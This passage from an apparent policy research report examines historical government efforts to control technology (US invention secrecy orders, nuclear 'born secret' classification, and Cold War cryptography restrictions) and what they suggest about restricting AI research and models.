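They also argue that belief in inevitability can help make itself true. If advanced AI does become inevitable, they write, it will be in large part because enough powerful competitors believed it was. This could happen, for example, in the two-state game. A government that thinks nobody can stop AI will expect its rival to advance, so it will advance too, and its rival will then have a reason to do the same.

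Their criticism damages Kurzweil's argument more than Vinge's. Kurzweil needed a historical trend to continue, while Vinge's argument from competition could hold even if every such trend had ended, as long as rivals still wanted an advantage. The criticism also applies to anyone who is certain that states will block AI, because they too must assume that a past pattern will continue, for example that governments will treat AI as they treated nuclear power.

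## How do patent secrecy orders work, and what do they do to invention?

Since 1951 the US government has been able to order private inventors to keep their ideas secret in peacetime, even if they used no public money. It has issued thousands of these secrecy orders, so their effects are easier to measure than those of most other attempts to control technology.

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing a description detailed enough for a skilled person to make the invention. That description could also help a foreign army, so the United States held back some patents during both world wars. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made the practice permanent.

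### From application to order

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screens every application. In a court filing described in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025), the union said that 25 of nearly 9,000 examiners do this as a side duty, spending little more than two minutes on each application. They check it against a list of sensitive subjects and send possible matches to an agency such as the Navy or the Department of Energy.

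The Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order if the agency's head concludes that disclosure would be detrimental to national security, according to the USPTO's *Secrecy and License To Export* (2025). The mildest type of order controls exports but lets the inventor share the invention for ordinary business in the United States. A stricter type requires the inventor to treat the application like any other classified document. A general order covers the remaining cases, including requests from agencies outside the Department of Defense.

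While an order is in force, the Patent Office keeps the application unpublished. It examines the application until the patent is ready to grant, then stops. The order binds everyone who knows about the invention (Nestor 2026, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*). It also bars the inventor from applying for patents abroad without permission.

Anyone who knowingly breaks an order risks up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, according to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*. The Commissioner can also declare the invention abandoned, and the inventor then loses any claim to compensation. An order lasts a year, but the agency can have it renewed every year without limit. In wartime it lasts until a year after the fighting ends.

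An inventor can petition the Patent Office to lift the order, but the office forwards the petition to a defence agency. If that fails, the inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Nestor thinks an appeal is unlikely to succeed, because the inventor may not know why the government objected. The Patent Office expects only about five petitions a year to lift an order, and about twenty to relax one or permit some disclosure.

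The inventor can also claim compensation for losses and for any government use of the invention. If the inventor and the agency cannot agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. But the inventor has to prove a loss despite not having been free to look for customers. A congressional committee concluded in 1980 that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real". In *Constant v. United States*, a court accepted that same year that an inventor could claim for lost financing and licensing deals, but after a trial the inventor received nothing because the evidence was too speculative.

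The Act applies only to patent applications, which leaves a large gap. An inventor who keeps an invention as a trade secret never goes through the screening. One who publishes first will probably escape an order too, since there is little left to protect. In 1979, after a dispute over secrecy orders on cryptographers, the director of the National Security Agency said that if an inventor had published in academic journals, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order".

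American law lets inventors publish an invention and still apply for a patent up to a year later. Nestor argues that a reform that took effect in 2013 weakened the Act by giving inventors more reason to publish first. But China and some European countries are much stricter about earlier publication, so inventors who want patents there still have a strong reason to apply before publishing.

Britain has a similar power under section 22 of its Patents Act. Allies also enforce some of each other's secrecy. *Invention Secrecy*, an online archive kept by the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group, lists agreements on secret patents between the United States and fifteen other countries.

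### Orders on private inventors

Most secrecy orders cover inventions that the government funded, so the government is mostly "silencing itself", as the Federation of American Scientists puts it. A "John Doe" order applies to a private inventor whose work the government has no property interest in. Agencies obtained 49 John Doe orders in 2016 and none in 2024.

John Doe orders are a form of prior restraint, so they may be unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Nestor argues that stopping inventors from disclosing their own ideas should be even harder to justify. She accepts that some inventions are dangerous enough to justify an order, so the Act as a whole may be constitutional even if particular orders are not.

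Courts have had few chances to decide whether the Invention Secrecy Act violates freedom of speech. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic argued that it did when they sued the US Air Force in 2014 over a secrecy order on their invention. The court dismissed that argument in 2015 because the government had already lifted the order, so the harm was in the past. The government then paid them $63,000 to settle their claim for compensation. If other courts follow this reasoning, an agency could avoid a ruling on the Act by lifting any order that an inventor challenges.

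### How many orders there are, and how long they last

The Federation of American Scientists publishes yearly figures from the Patent Office, many of them obtained under freedom of information law. Each fiscal year ends on 30 September.

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Lifted | New John Doe orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 4,942 | 108 | 81 | 29 |
| 2016 | 5,680 | 121 | 20 | 49 |
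| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 28 | 39 |
| 2018 | 5,792 | 85 | 77 | 43 |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the government issued 132 secrecy orders in 2017 and lifted 28, raising the total in force from 5,680 to 5,784. It lifted about 0.5% of the orders in force at the start of the year. If every order had that same chance of ending each year, the average order would last about two centuries (5,680 / 28 ≈ 203 years).

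A single year's figures are a poor guide to how long orders last, though. At the 2018 rate of 77 orders lifted, an order would last about 75 years on average, but in 2021 the government lifted none. The number of orders in effect fell from 5,909 in 1993 to 4,915 in 2005, so the government lifted more orders than it issued over that period.

Many orders end much sooner. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) examined patents filed between 1982 and 2000 whose secrecy orders had later been lifted. The orders lasted 4.1 years on average, and the longest lasted 23. The sample excludes orders still in force, so it can't show how long all orders last on average. Both this figure and the two-century estimate make sense if agencies lift some orders within a few years and renew the rest for decades.

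New orders affect a tiny share of inventions. The Patent Office receives roughly 600,000 applications a year, so the 132 new orders in 2017 were about one for every 4,500. Steve Hansen, a patent attorney with more than 25 years of experience, says in a video that he has never had a secrecy order come up (Hansen (2026), in *Your patent sucks*).

The number of new orders nearly tripled in 2024, to 356. The Navy and Air Force requested 281 of them, but the statistics don't show the reason for the increase. Squires (2026), the director of the Patent Office, told Congress that it received about 475,000 new applications in 2025, 2% more than in 2024. That means there was about one new order for every 1,300 new applications in 2024. This total may not count the same things as the 600,000, but even with the larger figure, the share of applications given orders more than doubled after 2017.

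The latest official total of secrecy orders in effect is 6,471 for 2024, listed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Hansen and the web page *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024) both give 6,543 for 2025, and the web page adds that the government issued 102 orders and lifted 30. These figures are consistent with the 2024 total (6,471 + 102 − 30 = 6,543), but neither Hansen nor the web page cites an official source, and the web page is dated before the year it describes.

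Just over half of the new orders between 2020 and 2024 were of the mildest type, which mainly controls exports. The total number of orders therefore overstates how many inventions the government has hidden completely.

### The Second World War programme

The government issued secrecy orders far more widely in the Second World War, on about one in 25 patent applications. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses this programme to study how secrecy affects invention. Officials issued about 11,200 orders from July 1940 and cancelled nearly all of them on 30 November 1945. An invention from 1940 could therefore stay secret for five years, while a similar one from 1945 stayed secret for only a few months.

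Gross tested whether the secrets had leaked by tracking words that first appeared in patent titles during the war, such as the names of new materials. He counted how often they appeared in other patents and in books. Words from the secret patents became markedly more common only in 1945, when the orders ended. This suggests that the secrets mostly were not published before then. The orders may not be the only reason, because the government also classified much of its own work. The test also can't detect what foreign spies learned.

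Secrecy also seems to have kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never considered for secrecy appeared in the catalogues, but almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 there was no significant difference. This suggests a delay of a few years, but the evidence comes from one company, and others may have sold substitutes.

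When officials made a larger share of a firm's wartime patent applications in a field secret, the firm was more likely to stop patenting in that field. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small firms and those without government research contracts. These firms may have stopped inventing in the field, or they may have continued without applying for patents. Gross thought they had more likely stopped, because large firms are usually better able to rely on trade secrets, yet their patenting changed less.

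The orders also affected people who might have built on the secret inventions. Gross measured this by counting citations, which are references in later patents to earlier inventions. Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a citation than those from 1940, after adjusting for differences between years and fields. He found no such effect among government contractors, who could ask for permission to share their secrets with military suppliers.

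Most of the lost citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the secret ones, and the gap later faded. Gross concluded that secrecy had prevented a generation of follow-on inventions, but he found no sign that whole lines of research had disappeared for good.

### Orders since the 1980s

A world war is an unusual time, so de Rassenfosse and colleagues studied peacetime secrecy orders. Because nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, they looked at the earlier patents that each secret invention had built on.

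Suppose a 1980 antenna patent leads to two improvements, and the government makes one of them secret. People who would have learned from the secret improvement may never develop their own, and the original patent will then receive fewer citations. De Rassenfosse and colleagues compared 505 earlier patents with an improvement that was made secret to 1,244 whose improvements had stayed public. The two groups matched in technical field and year, and were cited equally often before the secrecy began.

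Where secrecy lasted at least three years, the earlier patents received about 1.35 fewer citations during that time than the comparison group, a gap equal to 41% of the average of 3.31. The gap had not closed five years after the secret patents came out. Secrecy that lasted less than a year had no effect, as expected, since the Patent Office at the time published nothing until it granted a patent, which usually took about two years.

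A different statistical method gave a loss of 29%, so the exact size is uncertain. Some of the missing inventions may exist without patents or may be secret. But the drop was larger among firms that did no research for the Defense Department, and those firms would have had less reason to expect secrecy orders and avoid patents.

These are large effects on small areas of research. If each of the 132 orders issued in 2017 prevented ten later patent applications, the loss would be 1,320 applications, or about 0.2% of the 600,000 the Patent Office receives in a year. Secrecy orders on this scale restrict access to particular inventions and delay work that would have built on them, but they can hardly slow technology as a whole.

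A government could issue many more secrecy orders. In 2012, after the House of Representatives raised the idea, the Patent Office asked for comments on extending secrecy to inventions important to the country's "economic security". Companies and lawyers replied that this would discourage research or lead inventors to avoid the patent system. The legal test for a secrecy order is still national security.

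### Do the orders hide revolutionary machines?

Some people believe secrecy orders conceal revolutionary energy sources or propulsion methods. The web page *Patent Suppression Cross-Reference*, for example, cites a "leaked" 1971 list of sensitive subjects and gives its four main categories as power supply, propulsion, meteorology, and unique materials and devices.

The list is real, and the government released it in response to a freedom of information request, so no leak was needed. It has many more than four categories, since vehicles are group fourteen. Its subjects include chemical weapons, inflatable boats, computer-aided design and noise-making devices for psychological warfare.

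The list does cover energy, including solar generators, and it singles out those that turn more than 20% of sunlight into electricity. Many ordinary rooftop panels now do better than that. Being listed meant only that a defence agency would look at the application, so it doesn't show that the agency suppressed anything. A 2009 version has the same broad headings, but the government blacked out nearly everything beneath them.

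The inventions released from secrecy orders are mostly military. De Rassenfosse and colleagues found that many concerned radar and other directional radio, antennas, ammunition or explosives. The Federation of American Scientists also says such inventions typically have specific military uses. Two wartime cryptography inventions received patents only in 2000.

This evidence is limited because agencies choose which orders to lift, and the inventions they still hide could be more important than those they have released. Some inventions may also remain unknown after their orders end. When the Federation of American Scientists asked whether any invention released from secrecy in 2018 had since become a patent, the Patent Office had no record of one. A secrecy order also wouldn't prove that a machine worked, since an inventor can patent something that doesn't.

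The mass release of 1945 is better evidence, because officials opened almost all the files at once instead of choosing the harmless ones. The files described important advances in radar, synthetic rubber and fuel production, but no unknown source of energy. Fewer than 800 orders remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy, a revolutionary source whose existence had been public since the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan that August.

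## Did secrecy take whole branches of physics out of public research?

The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that AI was already illegal across most of the economy. He has since said that White House staff told him in 2024 that the government had classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics of AI. If this happened to physics, it would be a strong precedent for classifying other sciences.

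### Andreessen's account

Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, met senior White House staff in May 2024. In a podcast they recorded that July to explain why they were endorsing Donald Trump, Andreessen said the White House had replied that the government had made whole areas of physics state secrets "and that research vanished". He called the reply "verbatim" (Fortune, 2024).

In November Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials wanted "full government control" of AI through a few large companies, according to Grabien's *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*. In December he told the journalist Bari Weiss that officials had said entire branches of physics had become secret and stopped advancing. He repeated the story to the New York Times in January 2025. In the extract in Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture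 is changing*, he recalled asking how anyone could ban open-source AI, since it was only mathematics and code. The answer began, "We classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War."

Horowitz gave a milder version in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*, an interview with AWG (2026). He had objected that restricting AI models meant outlawing mathematics. The official replied that the government could do that and had done so with nuclear physics in the 1940s, and that "some of that stuff is still classified today". In this version, the official did not say that any research had vanished.

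Weiss later asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about the alleged plan to protect and control a few large AI companies. "I don't think it's true," he said, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. Altman had been in meetings with the administration and other companies and had heard nothing about such a plan. His denial is useful evidence about policy, but it doesn't show what an official said to Andreessen and Horowitz in a different meeting.

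The Biden administration's published policies were much milder than the plan Andreessen described. A 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report to the government, and in July 2024 the Commerce Department advised against restricting open-weight models for now. Andreessen also had an interest in the dispute, since he invests in start-ups and gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. Perhaps an official carelessly boasted about what the government could do, and Andreessen mistook the boast for a plan.

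The claim about physics is easier to check. The main history of the subject is *Restricted Data* (2021) by Alex Wellerstein, a historian of science who worked without a security clearance.

### Physicists who stopped publishing

Scientists began nuclear secrecy themselves. In 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Edward Teller wanted their colleagues to keep studying fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, but stop publishing the results in case Nazi Germany used them to build a bomb. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* quotes a passage in which Niels Bohr insisted that "secrecy must never be introduced into physics". A French group rejected the proposal to stop publishing and released its results.

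In 1940, with Europe at war, American physicists set up a committee to review fission papers before journals printed them, though no law required them to review or withhold papers. Researchers led by Glenn Seaborg sent the journal Physical Review two letters about their discovery of plutonium, but the details stayed unpublished until after the war, according to Inference.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that fission papers had disappeared from American and British journals. He guessed from their absence that both countries were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin about it.

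By then the US Army was taking over the research through the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In *Loose Talk*, Shapin (2021) cites Wellerstein's guess that perhaps 1% of the project's employees knew its purpose before the bombing of Hiroshima. Yet within days of the bombing, the government published a history of the project, the Smyth Report, which explained the basic physics of chain reactions. Smyth emphasised physics because the engineering was more sensitive. The report had sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946, and Soviet scientists read it in Russian.

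### Secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a legal category called Restricted Data. It covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilisation of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing fissionable material and using it to generate power. Anyone who passed on such data intending to injure the United States could face life imprisonment or death.

Restricted Data is "born secret", which means the law treats it as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, whereas ordinary information becomes secret when an official classifies it. The rule applies even to people who have never worked for the government. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, give the example of a Princeton undergraduate who works out such information independently. Wellerstein told D’Agostino (2021) that about three people probably wrote the "born secret" clause.

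The law was difficult to apply to information that was already public. In March 1950 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency then in charge of nuclear secrets, supervised the burning of thousands of copies of *Scientific American* that contained an article about the hydrogen bomb. According to *Born secret* (2021), other publications had already reported every statement that worried the government.

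A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 kept the Restricted Data category but let private companies own and operate reactors. Companies needed access to secret research to build an industry, so the Atomic Energy Commission began releasing it in bulk. It declassified enough for a 16-volume set from a 1955 conference in Geneva, and a second conference in 1958 produced 33 more volumes, according to Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues (2023), in *Roundtable Review 15-11*.

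### What closed and what reopened

| Field | Secrecy began | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| Basic physics of fission | 1940 | An outline in 1945, much more in 1955 and 1958 |
| Controlled fusion using magnets | 1951 | Nearly everything in 1958 |
| Laser fusion | Early 1960s | The main idea in 1972, most of the rest in 1993 |
| Modern uranium centrifuges | 1960 | The general principle, but not the best designs |
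| Hydrogen-bomb design | 1951 | The basic idea in 1979, but not the details |

Controlled fusion comes closest to Andreessen's description. It joins light atoms to release energy steadily, as a power station would need. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all studied it in secret in the early 1950s. Secrecy mostly made them repeat each other's work. When they shared their results in 1958, they found that they had come up with many of the same ideas and had the same trouble keeping hot gas inside a magnetic field.

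Laser fusion uses lasers to crush a tiny pellet of fuel, and some of its physics resembles that of a hydrogen bomb. Around 1970, the Atomic Energy Commission treated the ideas of KMS Fusion, a private company in Michigan, as Restricted Data and let the company continue only under a secrecy agreement. Even so, KMS reported fusion reactions from laser-compressed fuel in 1974. A group of university and government physicists later wrote a guide to what researchers in the field could publish. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that the group tried to let the science develop openly while protecting the parts that might help someone design a weapon.

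Isotope separation concentrates the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs use. Secrecy has lasted in this field because the same machines can produce uranium for both. American officials tried to get West Germany and the Netherlands to adopt similar rules for their centrifuges. Secrecy News (2021) dates the latest use of the born-secret power to 2001, when the Department of Energy classified parts of a laser method for enriching uranium that Silex, a private Australian company, had developed. US regulators still licensed a commercial plant to use the method in 2012.

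Secrecy therefore did take some areas of physics out of public research, in most cases for between five and thirty years. Government laboratories continued the work, often with far more money than universities could have provided. The government restricted access to the research but prevented little of it.

Physics outside these areas grew rapidly. American universities awarded roughly ten times as many physics doctorates around 1970 as in the late 1930s. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, opened in 1954 with a requirement to publish its results. Horowitz wondered whether classification had hidden something that would solve today's problems in fundamental physics, though he said he didn't know what the government had classified. Physicists in every other country would have had to miss such a discovery for decades, or their governments would have had to hide it too.

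Outsiders can't inspect everything that is still secret, but Wellerstein once received two copies of the same document in which different officials had blacked out different words. He could sometimes read the full text by combining them. He told D'Agostino that most of what officials remove is "really boring", such as the size of a nozzle.

### The hydrogen-bomb article

In 1979 the government tried to use the born-secret rule against The Progressive, a left-wing monthly. Howard Morland, a journalist writing for the magazine, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from encyclopaedias and other public sources, and from interviews with scientists and Department of Energy employees. He had no security clearance and no access to Restricted Data, according to Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*.

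The department offered to remove the sensitive parts. The editors wanted a public fight over secrecy and refused, so the government sued. It conceded that much of the information was public but argued that Morland had revealed concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Going to court also signalled that he had got the design roughly right.

In March 1979, Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned The Progressive from publishing the article, a prior restraint of the kind the Supreme Court had refused to allow in the Pentagon Papers case. In September, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing similar information to the article's. The government dropped the case, and The Progressive published the article in November.

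No appeals court has ever decided whether the born-secret rule violates freedom of speech. Warren's order was preliminary and doesn't bind other courts, so the rule remains law with no firm precedent for or against it. Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues include a review by the historian Michael Falcone, who thinks officials have long known that the courts could dismantle nuclear secrecy. If he is right, officials have a good reason to avoid another such case.

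### Did secrecy slow the spread of the bomb?

After the war, many American scientists thought other countries might be able to build a bomb within as little as five years. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Horowitz says this proves that secrecy achieved nothing, because Soviet spies copied the American design part for part. Wellerstein thinks the spies saved the Soviet Union little time, if any. He told D'Agostino that Soviet scientists used information from the physicist Klaus Fuchs to check their own work and set themselves a goal, but still had to investigate for themselves.

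In the longer run, nuclear weapons spread much less than people feared. In 1963, when four countries had them, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. He was arguing for arms control, so his figure was partly a warning about what would happen without it. Today nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them.

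Secret knowledge probably explains little of the gap between his warning and the outcome. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists without access to nuclear secrets to design a bomb, and they produced a credible design within about three years. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed one on paper from public information. These designs don't prove that the people who drew them up could have built a working weapon, but they suggest that a determined government could get past the design stage.

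Suppose a country needs ten years to build a plant that makes bomb fuel and two years to design the bomb, and works on both at once. If secrecy adds three years to the design work, the country still gets its bomb after ten years, but if secrecy adds three years to the fuel plant, the bomb arrives three years later. Secrets about making fuel should therefore matter more than the famous secrets of bomb design.

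Written plans saved time for countries that also had the factories, the skilled people and the will to continue. Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge plans from a Dutch contractor and used them in Pakistan's nuclear programme, and his network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The leak clearly helped Pakistan, but Iran and Libya have never built a bomb, and North Korea's first one used plutonium from a reactor.

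Other countries had the ability to build nuclear weapons but chose to stop or never to begin. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on it for protection, to end their weapons programmes. Germany and Japan could probably build bombs, but depend on American protection and belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Wellerstein gives politics, cost, treaties, allies and sabotage as reasons countries fail to get the bomb, and doubts that secrecy is usually decisive.

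He does take seriously one argument for secrecy, that it gives diplomats more time to stop a bomb project by making the bomb slower or more expensive to build. He told D'Agostino that this was hard to prove but not "a crazy argument". In his book he admits that after years of study he still doesn't know whether nuclear secrecy works.

### Would it work on AI?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Both technologies have civilian and military uses, could endanger whole societies and drive competition between powerful countries. Both also depend on scarce physical inputs, bomb fuel for nuclear weapons and advanced chips for AI. That similarity favours controls on materials, which seem to have mattered more than secret knowledge in the nuclear case.

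AI would be harder to keep secret than nuclear research was. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is useful throughout the economy, so hiding it would mean giving up far more. AI is also digital and difficult to detect. Private companies do much of the research, whereas in the 1940s the government could hide nuclear research partly because it employed or paid most of the people doing it. Hatz also describes an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord that even security as strict as the Manhattan Project's would let key AI ideas leak, leaving rival teams close behind.

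Wellerstein's doubts about nuclear secrets apply only partly to AI. He told D'Agostino that written information is rarely enough to build a technology, but a computer virus is an exception because its code is the finished product. A trained AI model is more like the virus than like a bomb design, since a thief who copies its parameters needs only suitable computers to run it. Keeping the parameters secret could therefore restrict access very effectively until someone leaks them. But the underlying mathematics, much of it ordinary linear algebra, is already in textbooks around the world.

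American law would also limit an attempt to repeat the nuclear precedent. Neither the general classification rules nor the Restricted Data rules would normally cover privately developed AI mathematics. Congress would probably have to pass a new law to make such work secret from the moment it is created, and that law would raise the free-speech question that the Progressive case left open.

The existing law might still apply to some AI models. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that explains how to build a nuclear weapon could be illegally communicating Restricted Data, even if it combined only public sources. A company can filter a closed model's answers. They suggest that an open-weight model might itself be "born secret" if anyone could extract the same information from it.

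## Have security agencies been able to hold back cryptography?

Cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, is mostly mathematics, so a government that wants to control it has to control ideas and the people who think of them, rather than a physical material like bomb fuel. From about 1969 to 2000, British and American security agencies kept important discoveries secret and tried to limit how strong the public's encryption could be. In autumn 2026, according to unnamed sources in several news reports, the US National Security Agency (NSA) asked AI companies to pause research that could break the codes protecting the internet.

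### Discoveries made twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which was difficult for an army with thousands of radios. In 1969 James Ellis, at the British code-breaking agency GCHQ, realised that a receiver could publish one key for locking messages and keep a different one for unlocking them. He couldn't find the mathematics to do it. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined the agency, found it in 1973.

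Cocks used the fact that it is easy to multiply two large primes but very hard to recover them from the product. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found nearly the same method in 1977, now known by their initials, RSA. For example, a receiver might pick the primes 3 and 11 and publish their product, 33, along with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to a secret exponent, 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. Anyone who knows the two primes can work out the secret exponent, because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, so that outsiders can't easily find them.

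In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, a colleague of Cocks, found a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University published the same method, along with the general idea of public keys, in *New Directions in Cryptography*. GCHQ revealed its own work only in December 1997, a month after Ellis died.

The NSA and the computer company IBM kept a method of breaking codes secret for much longer. In differential cryptanalysis, an attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the results. If some differences appear more often than they would by chance, the attacker can learn something about the key. IBM's researchers discovered this by 1974 while designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard (DES), and the NSA already knew about it. IBM strengthened the cipher against the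 attack and, after talks with the NSA, didn't explain why. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in 1990, and Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, disclosed the earlier discovery in 1994.

| Discovery | Known in secret | Made in public | Secret lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public keys | 1969 | 1976 | 7 years |
| A working method like RSA | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years |
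| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | At least 16 years |

GCHQ's secrecy probably delayed public-key encryption by a few years at most. Computers were too slow for GCHQ to make much use of the idea, and academics soon had their own reasons to want it. Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret longer, partly because few people outside the agencies studied ciphers before the mid-1970s. In 1987 the Japanese telephone company NTT introduced a cipher called FEAL, which was very weak against this attack. A flaw that only the NSA could exploit in a foreign cipher was useful to the agency because it reads foreign messages.

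The agencies probably didn't know about every attack, however. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui, a researcher at Mitsubishi Electric, published another one, linear cryptanalysis. DES resisted it less well, which suggests that its designers hadn't prepared for it.

### Pressure on researchers

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private citizen, warned an engineers' association that scientists might break export law by presenting cryptography papers at an international meeting. Stanford's lawyers thought they could defend a professor more easily than a student, so Martin Hellman gave his students' talks himself that October, and nobody prosecuted him.

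The following April, the government issued secrecy orders on two patent applications. One was for a cipher device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and the other was for a cheap voice scrambler designed by Carl Nicolai, an inventor in Seattle, and three partners. Davida's university protested publicly, and the government withdrew his order after about six weeks. Nicolai took his case to the press, and the government lifted his order that October. The NSA had the legal power to silence both men but backed down when the orders became a public embarrassment.

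Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had little to fear from such an order, because *Scientific American* described their method in August 1977, four months before they applied for an American patent. By publishing first, they lost the chance to patent it in most other countries.

The NSA could also gain influence over researchers by funding them. In 1980 the National Science Foundation, which pays for much American university research, told Adleman that it wouldn't fund the cryptographic part of his proposal because the NSA wanted to do so. Adleman refused the NSA's money because he feared the agency would then be able to classify his results. The foundation later agreed to fund the work.

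In 1981 a study group of the American Council on Education, which represents universities, recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Authors could ignore the agency's advice, so the arrangement depended on the goodwill of everyone who had a copy, including the authors. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle, and Xerox agreed. Someone who had received the paper for review passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

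The government also issued secrecy orders to people it could hardly hope to control. In January 1987 it ordered three Israeli researchers, Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, to keep secret a method of proving one's identity without revealing a password. They had already lectured on the method in several countries. The Army had requested the order, and the government cancelled it within days of the researchers disclosing the order. The NSA appears to have helped get it cancelled.

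### Weak keys for foreigners

The government had more success with products than with research, because a company that wants to sell software abroad can't ignore the law. Encryption was on the US Munitions List, along with tanks and missiles, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. From 1992 the department quickly approved software with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit DES key has 65,536 times as many.

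Forty bits soon offered little protection. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message encrypted by the export version of the Netscape web browser in eight days, mostly with about 120 ordinary workstations. Three years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second and could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

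Export rules were hard to apply to software that people could copy. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and it quickly spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case without charging him. The rules treated printed books more leniently than disks, so PGP's supporters published its code as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages.

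In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, an attempt to offer strong encryption that the government could still read. The chip used 80-bit keys and a secret NSA cipher. With each call it sent a block of data from which officials could recover the call's key if they had a second key unique to that chip. Two government agencies each held half of this second key and would hand over their halves when police had legal authority for a wiretap.

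The receiving chip rejected any call whose block failed a check. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that this check was only 16 bits long. A user could try false blocks until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average, and then use the strong cipher without the police being able to listen. Using the chip was also voluntary, and foreigners had little reason to buy a telephone that the US government could tap. The government had abandoned the chip by 1996.

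Courts also began to doubt the export rules. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department in 1992 whether he could publish an encryption program and a paper about it. Officials told him he would need a licence as an arms exporter. He sued in 1995 (*Bernstein v. United States*), and a federal judge ruled the next year that computer code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. An appeals panel agreed, two to one, in May 1999. The court then withdrew that ruling so that more judges could hear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. As in the dispute over the hydrogen-bomb article, the government avoided a final decision on its powers.

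The United States loosened its export rules in stages. In 1996 President Bill Clinton moved most encryption from the Munitions List to Commerce Department control. Companies could then export 56-bit products if they promised to add a way for officials to recover keys. The government dropped that condition in 1998. From January 2000 companies could sell products with keys of any length to most foreign customers after a single review, and anyone could post free source code after notifying the government. Foreign competition had weakened the case for limits. A 1999 survey by Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University found 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries.

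The export limits may have kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for up to eight years, from 1992 to 2000. The delay they caused was probably shorter, since most people had little use for encryption before they began shopping and banking online.

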